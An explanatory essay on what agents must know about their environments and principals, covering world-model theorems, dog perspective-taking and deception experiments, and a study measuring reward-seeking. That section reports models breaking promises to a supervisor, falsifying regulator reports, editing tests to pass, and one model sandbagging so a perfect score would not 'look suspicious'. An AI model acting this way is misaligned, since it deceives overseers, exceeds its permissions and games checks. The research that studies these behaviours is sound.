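A *causal model* is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, together with the probability of each effect given its causes. A record of correlations might show that a dog's owner wears boots on days when the walk is long. A causal model also predicts whether the walk would still be long if somebody hid the boots.

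In the theorem, someone changes the agent's environment by fixing a variable at some value, shifting it or flipping it, or by choosing among such changes at random with known probabilities. The agent learns which change was made. For almost all tasks that meet two conditions described below, if the agent has zero regret under every such change, its choices reveal the complete causal model of everything that affects its score.

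The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a household robot decides whether to cook before its owner comes home. Cooking scores one point more than not cooking if the owner arrives hungry, and one point less otherwise. An observer wants to know *p*, the probability that the owner is hungry after a late meeting, but can only watch the robot.

1. The observer arranges a late meeting and tells the robot. The robot cooks, so *p* is at least one half.
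2. The observer finds a change that reverses the decision. If a colleague gives the owner a large meal, the robot does not cook.
3. The observer draws lots, so that the late meeting happens with probability *q* and the large meal with probability 1 − *q*. The robot knows *q* but not the result. On average, cooking now gains *q*(2*p* − 1) − (1 − *q*), which simplifies to 2*pq* − 1.
4. The observer varies *q* until the robot switches, which an optimal robot does when 2*pq* = 1. If it starts cooking once *q* passes 0.625, then *p* = 0.8.

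If the same procedure gives a probability of 0.3 on days without a meeting, meetings make the owner hungry. The observer can recover the whole diagram and its probabilities by repeating the procedure for each variable. The robot does not have to contain anything that looks like a diagram, because the theorem concerns only the information in its choices.

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also proved a version for agents whose regret is at most δ. The recovered probabilities can then be wrong by an amount proportional to δ when δ is small, and the observer may miss some weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with a slightly inaccurate causal model can still keep its regret low.

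If an agent's choices reflect probabilities that are wrong by more than this margin, its regret must therefore exceed δ under some change. Suppose the robot behaves as though *p* were 0.6. It still cooks after an ordinary late meeting and does nothing after a large meal, so its error doesn't show on those days. But it doesn't cook until *q* passes 0.83, so it makes the wrong choice whenever *q* is between 0.625 and 0.83, and loses up to a third of a point. Similarly, the error of the dog that obeys whoever holds the food doesn't show until a stranger is holding it.

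The theorem shows that the wrong model fails in some situation, but not that the agent will ever meet that situation. It also assumes that the agent succeeds under an enormous range of changes, which no dog or robot has shown it can do. Richens and Everitt expect that agents able to handle a narrower range have learned part of the causal model.

One of the two conditions excludes tasks in which the same policy is best in all circumstances. For example, if the owner always wants dinner, the robot can ignore meetings. The other condition excludes tasks in which the agent's decision changes the things its score depends on. That is a serious restriction for an assistant, since advice and flattery change the person who receives them, but Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the causal result to such tasks in 2025.

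### Reading a model off an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) considered new goals instead of new surroundings. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state never changes. The agent sees the current state completely, has at least two actions and never chooses at random. A *world model* here is an estimate of *P*.

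A goal may be a sequence of steps, and the number of steps is its *depth*. A goal may also be a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine or find an engineer. To choose well, it has to judge which is more likely to work, so its choice shows something about what it expects.

The proof uses either-or goals to reveal these expectations. Suppose a delivery robot must ring a doorbell ten times, and succeeds if the resident opens the door either more than *r* times or at most *r* times. Both outcomes can't happen, and the robot's actions show which one it is pursuing. If the resident answers 70 per cent of the time, an optimal robot pursues "more than *r*" when *r* is 6 or less, and "at most *r*" when it is 7 or more. An observer who sees the robot switch at 7 can infer that the probability of an answer is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More rings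 would narrow the range.

The theorem covers any agent that achieves every goal up to depth *n* with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability of success. Its choices determine an estimate *P̂* that satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With *P* = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and *n* = 101, the estimate is within 0.07 of the truth. An agent half as likely to succeed as the best possible one must still have the probability right to within 0.03 if it can handle goals of depth 1,001. For small δ and large *n*, the error shrinks faster, on the order of δ/√*n* + 1/*n*.

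The guarantee is much weaker for rare events, such as a fire at night. If *P* is one in a thousand, then with δ = 0.1 and *n* = 101 the permitted error is nearly five times *P*, so the agent may behave as though the event never happened.

The formula also fails at depth 1, so Richens and colleagues proved a separate result for agents that look only one step ahead. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. They constructed a one-step agent that is optimal whatever the true probability, so nobody can recover the probability from its behaviour. Success at one-step tasks therefore does not limit how wrong an agent's model may be. A guide dog that stops at each kerb for an immediate reward may be close to this case.

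An agent with a one-step task may still learn a model. Richens and Everitt cite a language model that researchers trained only to predict legal next moves in the board game Othello. The language model developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, its predictions changed to match.

Richens and colleagues tested their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, which violates the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that the procedure can work even when an agent is not competent at every goal, at least in a small artificial world.

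These proofs show that an agent's policy encodes a model, but leave open whether the agent plans with the model or knows anything in a deeper sense. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, argue for a stricter standard. They point out that a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table, and they see no use in saying that such a program has a model of the game. Their definition requires that a simple function can translate the network's internal state into facts about the world.

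The procedure could also be used to find a wrong model. If an agent acts almost optimally according to its own beliefs, the same questions reveal those beliefs, whether or not they are true. An observer could in principle offer the delivery robot bets about doorbells and discover that it behaves as though nobody ever answers on Sundays.

An agent that can pursue new goals in familiar surroundings may know less than one that can cope with new surroundings. Suppose a man is tense whenever he wears a suit. A robot could carry out every task in his house without knowing whether the suit makes him tense or he puts it on because of something that worries him. But if all his suits were at the cleaner's, the robot would need to know which explanation was right to predict whether he would still be tense.

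The assumption that the agent sees everything matters a great deal when the environment includes people, because a robot can see what people wear but not what worries them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partly hidden environments and to agents that sometimes choose at random. But it notes that if every state looks the same to the agent, the best policy does not depend on the probabilities, so nobody can recover them from the agent's behaviour.

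### Success with some other model

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a result that sounds similar but requires much less. If an agent can keep itself and its environment within an acceptable set of states indefinitely, there is a set *R* of acceptable combinations of agent state and environment state that the pair never leaves. An observer can then interpret an agent in state *x* as believing that the environment is in one of the states paired with *x* in *R*. These attributed beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives new information.

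The beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" is always that the door is where it should be. A detective's beliefs change with every clue, and in that case the interpretation captures real knowledge. The theorem covers both because the observer partly chooses the model.

An observer can always interpret a successful agent as modelling its true environment, but another interpretation may be simpler or more useful. Virgo and colleagues explicitly allow for an agent that "believes" it is in a different environment from its real one. As with the calculator with swapped labels, one observer might describe a well-behaved dog as modelling a household and another as modelling a wolf pack, provided that the pack beliefs also fit everything the dog does and senses.

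This is compatible with the theorems about world models because those theorems require much more of the agent. If an agent has one job in one place, an observer can describe its model in many ways. Each new goal or change of surroundings that the agent handles rules out some of those descriptions.

### Agents that have to work out where they are

In the causal theorem, the agent is told what has changed, but people often don't announce changes. A dog that moves to a new family, or an assistant that gets a message from a different client, has to notice the difference for itself. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents in this position.

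Two environments are control-equivalent if the same actions are good enough in both for every relevant goal and state. An agent doesn't have to tell such environments apart, however different they are. But suppose two environments require incompatible actions at a point that looks the same in both, and any good policy is likely to reach that point. Then an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must arrive there with different memories depending on which environment it is in. The worse a wrong action would be, the more clearly its memory has to separate the two.

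One experiment tested this in a small maze with a corridor leading to a fork. Half of the runs swapped the "up" and "down" controls without telling the agent. An agent without memory reached the correct end only 19 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, because contradictory lessons in training had left it indecisive at the fork. Agents with memory succeeded 75 to 88 per cent of the time, and a memoryless agent that was told whether the controls were swapped always succeeded.

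Yamin and colleagues then tried to predict from each agent's internal state whether the controls were swapped. When an agent first reached the fork, their predictions were no better than chance. After it had tried one branch and come back, the predictions were at least 97 per cent accurate for the agents with memory, but still no better than chance for the agent without it.

The agents with memory could correct themselves because a wrong step in the maze did almost no harm, but a wrong step by the guide dog in the fire could be dangerous.

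### From the environment to the principals

People are part of an agent's environment, but these theorems require a model of them only where success depends on facts about them. Richens and Everitt's main example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a new treatment. She can't experiment on them, so she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and symptoms. She needs to know who visits them only if visitors affect their recovery.

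Suppose an AI writes mathematical proofs for an automatic checker and succeeds if the checker accepts them. Who the client is has no causal effect on the score, so the AI could mistake every schoolchild for a professor without losing a point. It does need an accurate model of logic and of the checker. Its overseer matters only if she can affect the score, for example by replacing the checker or rejecting long proofs.

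Now suppose the client asks the AI to explain the proof in a way she can follow. A professor and a schoolchild need different explanations, so an AI that assumes every client is a professor will fail the child. To help a client who has misremembered a definition, the AI needs to know how that mistake affects what she understands. But it can still be wrong about her age, her nationality and why she wants the proof, as long as none of these changes which explanation would work.

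A single model of a principal can therefore contain both harmless and harmful errors. Whether an error is harmful depends on the task and on the changes the agent will face, so a principal cannot tell from the model alone.

Whether a new situation demands an accurate model also depends on what counts as success. If the client mistypes the statement she wants proved, the checker will accept a proof of the mistyped version. The AI then meets the checker's standard without any model of her, but it hasn't behaved as intended, because whether the proof is useful to her depends on what she meant.

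Richens and colleagues avoid this problem because their agents receive each goal as an exact formula, and their theorem doesn't require a model of whoever wrote it. People rarely express their wishes so exactly, which is why some researchers have machines learn wishes from human choices instead. An AI that knows nothing about a client can serve her if she types exactly what she wants, but when she leaves something out or gets it wrong, the AI needs to know enough about her to tell what she meant.

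## The view that an accurate model is not enough

An AI that explains a proof to a schoolchild has to know which steps she will find hard. If the proof has a gap, the AI can use the same knowledge to hide it from her.

People who hold a third view accept that an agent may need to know a great deal about its principals, but deny that this knowledge makes it behave as intended. Knowing what its overseers see, want and reward can help an agent serve them, but it can also help the agent evade their control, so its behavior depends on how it uses that knowledge. A con artist, for example, may understand a widow's hopes and fears more accurately than her son does, and use that understanding to cheat her.

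### AI that knows little about people

In 2019, the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant responded to this danger by urging caution about designs for advanced AI that rely on models of people and asking for more work on designs that don't. An AI that works only on physics or engineering might be very useful while knowing almost nothing about its principals, like the system that writes proofs for an automatic checker.

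Garrabrant later explained that he was worried mainly about oversight. He thought that with perhaps twenty years of effort, researchers might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people. He saw no hope of telling whether a system that thinks about people does so to manipulate them or for legitimate reasons. Overseers could therefore treat any sign of thinking about people as an alarm in a physics system, but not in a personal assistant, which thinks about people all the time.

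This advice conflicted with two popular plans for making AI safe. In one, the AI learns what a person wants by interacting with her. In the other, people help train the AI by showing it how to break problems down and by checking its reasoning. Both plans give the AI information about people. An overseer who comments on how the AI reached a bridge design shows it how she thinks and what satisfies her, while she would reveal little about herself if she only checked whether the bridge holds the required load.

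Critics agreed that a system with less information about people would be further from manipulating them. They objected that overseers who stop checking an AI's reasoning lose a chance to notice when it goes wrong, which may be the greater danger. They also thought that a machine could learn reasoning from people much more easily than it could discover it through something like evolution. A system that knows little about people will serve them less well in many jobs. It cannot teach or sell, and if a client mistypes a theorem, it will prove the mistyped version. Even so, one critic favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

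Developers have since done the opposite and built language models that contain a great deal of information about people, so overseers have to ask how the models use it.

### Forbidden food

Dogs also learn a lot about people, and forbidden food gives them a reason to use that knowledge against a person's wishes. *Canine perspective-taking* (Huber and Lonardo, 2023) reviews many experiments in which a person tells a dog not to take a piece of food and then changes what she herself can see or hear. Dogs steal more when the person leaves, turns her back or closes her eyes than when she watches them.

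Bräuer, Call and Tomasello (2004), in *Visual perspective taking in dogs (Canis familiaris) in the presence of barriers*, tested whether dogs also take account of objects that block a person's view. Dogs ate the forbidden food in about 80 per cent of trials when a barrier hid it from the person, and in about 56 per cent when the barrier was placed where it hid nothing. Because the dogs might have felt safer behind something solid, the researchers also varied the barrier. Dogs stole the food in about 76 per cent of trials when a large barrier hid both the food and their approach, 69 per cent when the large barrier had a window through which the person could see the food, and 63 per cent when a small barrier hid the food but not their approach. A feeling of protection does not explain the window's effect, but that effect was modest and the test used only 17 dogs.

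In 2013, Juliane Kaminski and colleagues used lamps instead of barriers. A person forbade 28 dogs to take food in a room where one lamp could light her and another could light the food. Huber and Lonardo give the average share of trials in which the dogs stole it:

| | Food lit | Food dark |
|---|---|---|
| **Person lit** | 41% | 66% |
| **Person dark** | 60% | 83% |

Switching off the lamp over the food raised theft by 25 points when the lamp over the person was on, and switching off the lamp over the person raised it by 19 when the lamp over the food was on. A simple rule such as "steal when it is dark" could explain these rates. The dogs' hesitation is better evidence that they took account of what the person could see. While she was in the room, they waited longer before taking lit food than unlit food, whether or not she was lit. When she left, they took lit food faster than unlit food,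 so they did not generally dislike lit food. A further experiment suggested that the room's overall brightness affected whether dogs stole, while the light on the food affected how long they hesitated.

Kundey, De Los Reyes and colleagues (2010) studied sound rather than sight in *Domesticated dogs (Canis familiaris) react to what others can and cannot hear*. They hung 18 small bells across the opening of each of two boxes and removed the ringers from one set. An experimenter first commanded each dog not to take a treat from a plate, to establish that she controlled the food. She put a treat in each box, moving it against the bells so the dog could hear which box was noisy. She then sat between the boxes, either looking straight ahead or with her head between her knees.

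All ten pet dogs tested with her head down went to the silent box, compared with four of the ten tested while she looked ahead. Among shelter dogs, the figures were nine of ten and four of ten. If dogs chose at random, all ten in a group would pick the silent box about once in a thousand groups. A preference for silence doesn't explain the result either, because the dogs would then have chosen the silent box when she was looking as well. Each dog chose only once, so it could not have learned the answer during the test.

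Kundey and colleagues argue that dogs rarely meet jingle bells, so they could not have learned what happens when bells ring near a person who isn't looking. They conclude that the dogs represented what the person could hear. But a dog that has raided a kitchen bin may have learned that a clattering lid brings someone in from the next room, and it could apply that lesson to bells.

Dogs do not always hide what they are doing when they have the chance. In *Domestic dogs conceal auditory but not visual information from others* (2013), Braeuer, Keckeisen and colleagues tested dogs that could not see the experimenter while they reached for forbidden food. By Huber and Lonardo's account, 87 per cent of dogs chose the silent approach when she stayed to listen, compared with 53 per cent when she had left and 44 per cent when she had encouraged them to eat. But when the dogs could reach through either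 an opaque tunnel or a transparent one that exposed them to her view, only 52 per cent chose the opaque one. The layout may have made it hard for the dogs to judge which tunnel she could see through.

All these dogs may have understood less than their success suggests. In *Canine perspective taking*, Huber, van der Wolf and colleagues (2025) report that their dogs avoided stealing in the line of sight of a person the dogs could only hear. They note, however, that other researchers explain the barrier and darkness results by what the dog itself can see. A dog could follow the rule "food is safe where I can't see the person" without any idea of the person's point of view, and could still use that rule to disobey as long as it correctly predicts when the person will step in.

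A dog that leaves a roast alone only while its owner is in the room looks to her just like a dog that always leaves roasts alone. The more accurately the dog can tell when she is watching, the less she can learn from watching it about how it behaves when she is away.

Dogs that know the same thing about a person may also differ in whether they act on it. Marianne Heberlein and colleagues offered 171 dogs two forbidden treats, one behind an opaque barrier and one behind a transparent barrier, with the owner on the far side. Overall, 64 per cent first took the treat that the owner could not see. Huber and Lonardo report that this preference appeared in breeds that work independently, such as hounds and sled dogs, but not in breeds that work closely with people, such as shepherds and retrievers. The experiment does not show whether the shepherds and retrievers understood the barriers equally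 well but had less interest in evading their owners, or paid less attention to the barriers.

### Misleading a competitor

Heberlein and two colleagues then tested, in *Deceptive-like behaviour in dogs*, whether dogs would lead a person to the wrong place. During training, each dog met two unfamiliar partners. One gave the dog the food. The other, according to Quartz, put the sausage in her pocket and showed the dog her empty hand. The dog's owner always cooperated.

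*Deceptive-like behaviour in dogs (Canis familiaris)* (2017) describes a test with three boxes, one containing a favourite food (sausage), one a less attractive food and one nothing. The dog led one of the partners to a box, and afterwards it could lead its owner to one. The dog lost the sausage if it led the competitive partner there, but leading her to the empty box left the sausage in place for the owner's turn.

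A dog choosing at random would lead a person to the sausage a third of the time. Pendergrass reports in *Are Dogs Less Honest Than We Think?* that the dogs led the cooperative partner to the sausage more often than that on both days. They led the competitive partner to it about as often as chance on the first day and less often than chance on the second. On the second day, they also led the competitive partner to the empty box more often than they led the cooperative partner there.

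The change between the two days suggests that the dogs learned from losing sausages. They only had to expect that the competitive partner would keep whatever she found, and did not have to want her to believe anything false. The dogs had accurate expectations of both women and used those expectations to help one and mislead the other. However, the competitor was a stranger who had never shared food with them, so the experiment does not show that dogs would treat their owners the same way.

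### Why two aims can look the same

Developers train many AI systems with reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task, an automated process called the *grader* scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. On a programming task, for example, the grader may run the system's code and check whether it passes a set of tests.

Developers hope that an AI system will learn to do what they want, but it may instead learn to do what it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). By their definition, a system seeks reward only if it represents its grader and uses its beliefs about the grader to decide what to do. A simple game-playing program that circles endlessly to collect points instead of finishing a boat race is not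 reward-seeking, because it represents no grader.

Suppose an AI has promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool but can't finish its task without it. What it does depends on its aim and on what it believes the grader and the developers want.

| What the AI believes | AI that aims at reward | AI that aims at the developers' wishes |
|---|---|---|
| The grader and the developers both want honesty. | Keeps the promise | Keeps the promise |
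| The grader rewards finishing the task, and the developers want honesty. | Breaks the promise | Keeps the promise |
| The grader rewards honesty, and the developers want the task finished. | Keeps the promise | Breaks the promise |

Watching an AI cannot reveal whether it seeks reward or cares about the developers' wishes until it believes that the grader and the developers want different things. More training may not help either. A reward-seeking AI that predicts the grader correctly scores as well as one that cares about the developers' wishes, so training does not penalise it, and it scores better where the grader makes mistakes.

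Højmark and colleagues expect the difference to matter most when oversight is missing or flawed. An AI that wants only the grader's approval has no particular reason to do what its developers want when no grader is present. Some reward-seeking systems might value approval for its own sake, while others might seek it to keep their developers from modifying them. The researchers do not try to separate these motives, since both lead the system to follow the grader when it is present.

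Sometimes an AI states its aim in its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite a case that Anthropic reported, in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution. The model reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It had an accurate idea of what an overseer would notice and used that knowledge to avoid detection.

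Written reasoning is an unreliable guide, though, because a system may act on beliefs it never writes down. Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Fable 5 reasoned about graders without mentioning them. When researchers weakened the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it received less reward in training. Højmark and colleagues therefore looked for a measure based on behaviour, asking how much a system's actions would change if it held different beliefs about the grader.

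### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

The simplest method would be to state the grader's preference in the instructions, but the researchers wanted to use invented preferences, some of them implausible, which a capable AI might not believe. It might also realise that someone was testing it. In one trial, a model wrote that it should do what users wanted because graders would reward that. In another, it treated the grader's stated preference as a trap.

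The researchers turned to *synthetic document finetuning*, which gives a model a belief through further training on invented documents. It works in three steps:

1. The researchers describe a world in which a chosen claim is true, for example that OpenAI's grader gives higher marks to code with double quotation marks.
2. A language model breaks the description into separate facts and expands them into thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers.
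3. The researchers train the AI to predict the text of these documents, much as it learned from ordinary writing in its original training.

During the tests, the AI does not see the documents and has to remember what it learned from them. The documents describe what the grader and others prefer, but not how AI systems respond, so that the AI can't simply imitate behaviour it has read about. It is unclear how firmly models hold beliefs learned this way, but in earlier work they applied them to related tasks and kept them under hostile questioning.

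At first, the researchers gave each model a belief about only one authority, and the results were misleading. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leaders, then gave it documents in which European Union law required a particular style of code. The model reasoned that the leaders must support the law, so it adopted the style. Similarly, a model that wanted to please users might follow the grader's preferences because it assumed users shared them.

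To prevent this, they made the documents describe a conflict. Half of them, 4,600 documents, said that the grader wanted one style, and the other 4,600 said that another party, such as users, wanted the opposite. If a model then follows the grader, it can't be because it believes the other party wants the same thing.

One copy of the model is still not enough, because it might have used double quotation marks anyway. The researchers therefore trained a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. If *R* is the share of programs with a feature *f*, *G* is the grader and *D* is the rival authority, the effect is

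*R*(*G* wants *f*, *D* wants the opposite) − *R*(*G* wants the opposite, *D* wants *f*).

If a model uses double quotation marks in 70 per cent of its programs whatever it believes, the difference is zero. If it uses them in 90 per cent when the grader wants them and 50 per cent when the rival does, the difference is 40 points in the grader's favour. A negative difference would mean that the model follows the rival's preference over the grader's.

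For most comparisons, the researchers replaced each rate *R* with its log-odds, ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)). A habit that is almost universal can rise by only a few percentage points, and log-odds give more weight to changes near 0 and 100 per cent. A rise from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies the odds by 11, while a rise from 50 to 59 per cent multiplies them by 1.4.

The researchers checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right aim for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version meant to please users slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers attribute this to weak training and the original model's lean towards the grader, and they note that the training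 did move it towards users. That is plausible, but the method's clearest failure still involved the choice between users and the grader, which matters a great deal in practice.

### Promises and graders

The main experiment used checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) from a reinforcement learning run meant to make OpenAI's o3 more capable. These checkpoints had no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

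The researchers began with matters of programming style that have no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and EU law against each other in pairs, and tested which one the model followed at four checkpoints. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the model followed the grader more strongly as training went on, whichever authority opposed it. Its preference between two of the other authorities changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing documents, the effects in those comparisons should have grown too. The trend towards the grader was strong on short programming tasks but uncertain on some others.

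The researchers then applied the method to honesty. In one task, the AI needs administrator rights to use an editing tool, but a supervisor grants them only if it promises never to use that tool. The AI can finish the task only by breaking its promise. From the documents, one copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing at any cost while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse.

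| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

At the early checkpoint, the odds of a broken promise roughly doubled when the AI believed that the grader rewarded finishing. At the late checkpoint, the same belief multiplied the odds by nearly 70. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the AI could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report to regulators.

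At the early checkpoint, both copies broke the promise much less often than the model had before it read any documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty and promises made the model more honest in general. The rates of 40 and 24 per cent are therefore a poor guide to how the original model behaved, though the difference between them still shows the influence of the grader. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading the documents as it did when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, so the documents did not make it dishonest, but it became more honest when it came to believe that honesty was rewarded.

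In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leaders regard any broken commitment as a failure. It also predicted that its code would fail the grader's tests if it stopped. It then made the promise, called this deception in its own reasoning, and used the tool. It could correctly state what the documents had taught it about the leaders' wishes, but it acted on what it expected the grader to reward.

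Assuming that OpenAI's leaders want honesty, the copy that usually kept its promise behaved as they intended in 91 per cent of cases while believing that they wanted the opposite. Its good behaviour depended on its belief about the grader. Correcting only its belief about the leaders would not have changed how a purely reward-seeking model behaved. Convincing this copy that the grader rewarded finishing would probably have led it to break promises, as the other copy did.

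### Training to cheat

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b and another downloadable model, Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks with automatic tests. The training rewarded passing the tests by any method, and both models learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems.

The researchers gave the cheating models and the originals the same documents about programming style. On short tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building a list was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 2 and 15 points. The documents did not mention tests that a model could edit, so the cheating models had apparently become more responsive in general to whatever they believed the grader wanted.

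The smaller effect in Kimi K2.5 matched Redwood's impression that this model had internalized its training less. Documents about OpenAI may also have been less relevant to it. On the promise-breaking task, its shifts in programming style were small or even opposite to the grader's preferences, and the estimates were very uncertain.

When a grader accepts cheating, the model can learn that passing the grader is different from doing what the developers want, and learning this can do more damage than the cheating itself. Developers can partly prevent this through inoculation prompting, which means asking for the unwanted behaviour during training.

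### How far to trust the measurement

The evidence for the increase in reward-seeking comes from a single training run of one family of models. Most of the tasks were short programming exercises, far simpler than the long projects in which a reward-seeking AI could do the most harm. The method also compares only the authorities the researchers chose. An AI might care more about something they left out, such as OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

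Each reported rate comes from one round of document training. When the researchers repeated one round five times with an earlier recipe, the results stayed within 6 percentage points. That spread is reassuringly small compared with a difference of 78 points, although any two of the five rounds shared more than 80 per cent of their documents. The documents about one authority may also have been more persuasive than those about another. This could distort the result at a single checkpoint, but it cannot easily explain why the same documents had a much larger effect later in training.

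A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. Models often recalled the implanted facts when asked about them directly, but not during complicated tasks. A model that ignores the grader would score near zero, but so would one that fails to recall what the documents said about the grader. The researchers had to adjust the documents and the training many times before the method worked reliably, so a low score on a new model could just mean that the method needs more adjustment.

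Højmark and colleagues found no clear case of a model expressing doubt about its implanted beliefs, but they are unsure whether this will last. A more capable system might notice that someone had altered its beliefs and work out why. If it then hid its preference for the grader, it would get the same low score as a system without that preference.

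## How much dogs know about what people see and believe

All three views draw on dogs, so it matters what a dog's model of a person contains. A dog that waits until its owner turns her back before taking a sausage may have a fairly rich model of her and know that she can't see it. Or its model may be thin, and it may have learned only that sausages are safe to take when backs are turned.

### Behaviour reading and mind reading

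A behaviour reader links what it observes about people directly to what they do next. A mind reader first takes a person's turned back as a sign that she can't see, and then works out from that what she will do.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has long argued that experiments rarely distinguish an animal that understands seeing from one that has learned to respond to observable cues. Whatever shows a dog that a person can see is observable, so the dog could have linked it to the person's behaviour without any idea of seeing. Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli made similar objections to claims about animals in general, and Monique Udell and Clive Wynne applied them to dogs. Huber and Lonardo mention that dogs respond to some signs of inattention but not to others, and that they respond more to things they have met at home. Both facts support the objections, because a dog with a general idea of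 seeing shouldn't need separate practice with closed eyes, blindfolds and buckets over the head.

The extra step would be useful because it reduces how much the dog has to learn. Suppose a dog can recognize five signs of a person being unable to see, and might respond in four ways, such as stealing, or begging from someone else. Linking every sign to every act takes 5 × 4 = 20 lessons. If the dog instead links each sign and each act to the idea "she can't see", it needs only 5 + 4 = 9, and when it learns a sixth sign, that sign can prompt all four acts without further lessons. A mind reader should therefore cope better with new situations.

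The two accounts also predict different experimental results. If dogs read behaviour, they should tell an informed person from an uninformed one only when the two look or act differently in some familiar way. Dogs that read minds should tell them apart on the first attempt, even when both people behave identically and only one could have seen what happened.

### The Guesser and the Knower

Primatologists devised the Guesser–Knower task for chimpanzees. The basic version for dogs works like this:

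1. The dog sits with its owner, facing four opaque containers that all smell of sausage.
2. An experimenter puts up a screen so that the dog can't see the containers.
3. The "Guesser" leaves the room, and the "Knower" puts food in one container.
4. The Guesser returns, and the screen comes down.
5. The Knower points to the container with the food, while the Guesser points to an empty one.
6. The dog goes to a container and eats whatever is in it.

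The two people swap roles between trials, so a dog can't succeed by always trusting the same one. Maginnity and Grace ran several versions in 2014 with up to 16 dogs, without first training them to tell the two roles apart. According to the Psychonomic Society's *#caninecog*, 13 of the 16 dogs followed the Knower on the first trial of the basic version.

In *Dogs demonstrate perspective taking based on geometrical gaze following*, Catala, Mang and colleagues (2017) repeated part of this work with another 16 dogs and added a harder test. The table shows how often dogs chose the Knower's container.

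| What happened while someone hid the food | Maginnity and Grace | Catala and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The Guesser was out of the room | 73% | 72% |
| The Guesser covered her eyes, the Knower her cheeks | 64% | – |
| The Guesser looked at the ceiling | 62% | – |
| Both looked in the same direction, but only the Knower could see | – | 62% |
| Both watched | 58% | 56% |

When both people watched, the "Knower" was the one who handled the food, and the dogs' slight preference for her could have been due to chance. A preference for whoever handles food may still explain part of the 73 per cent. It can't explain the results with covered eyes, the ceiling or the shared direction of gaze, because a third person hid the food in those tests.

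The dogs in the ceiling test may also have avoided the person staring at the ceiling because she was behaving oddly, since dogs seldom see anyone do that while food is about. Catala and colleagues designed their harder test to remove such differences in behaviour. The two informants knelt on either side of the man who hid the food, and both looked down and towards the same side of the room, so that the Knower was looking towards him and the other informant was looking away. Thirteen of the 16 dogs chose the Knower on the first trial, and they did not improve over the next 23 trials, so they hadn't learned the answer during the test. Only three dogs reliably preferred her individually, but the group's preference remained when the researchers left those three out.

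Catala and colleagues concluded that dogs can use a person's position and the direction she faces to work out what she can see. They also offered a simpler explanation. Pet dogs learn every day that people who look towards a thing are more useful guides to it than people who look away, and they could apply that lesson to things behind a screen.

A later experiment by the same laboratory, described in Huber's review *Popperian Dogs* (2026), makes the simpler explanation more likely. In the 2017 experiment, the Knower was supposed to look straight to the side, but Huber suspects that she sometimes followed the hiding with her head and eyes. In the later experiment, both informants stared at the wall without moving, and the dogs no longer chose the Knower more often than chance. They did prefer her when the Guesser turned her back on the containers.

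So dogs may have needed to see that somebody was inattentive, and a few small head movements may have produced the 62 per cent. However, the dogs in the new experiment behaved inconsistently across conditions and when the researchers repeated the tests within a year. If the task gives unstable results for the same dog, a failure is weak evidence about what that dog can do.

### An adviser who missed the move

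Knowing what a person has seen is useful mainly because it shows what she believes. Someone with a false belief acts on that belief rather than on the facts, so a dog that knows only where the food is will wrongly predict what she will do.

Lonardo, Völter and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs follow human misleading suggestions more often when the informant has a false belief*, tested 260 dogs once each. Each dog watched one experimenter put food in a bucket and then move it to a second bucket. Another experimenter, the adviser, then recommended the first bucket, which was now empty. Her advice had always been right in the practice rounds. Some dogs had seen her watch the move, so she knew the bucket was empty. Others had seen her leave the room before the move and return after it, so she seemed to believe the food was still in the first bucket.

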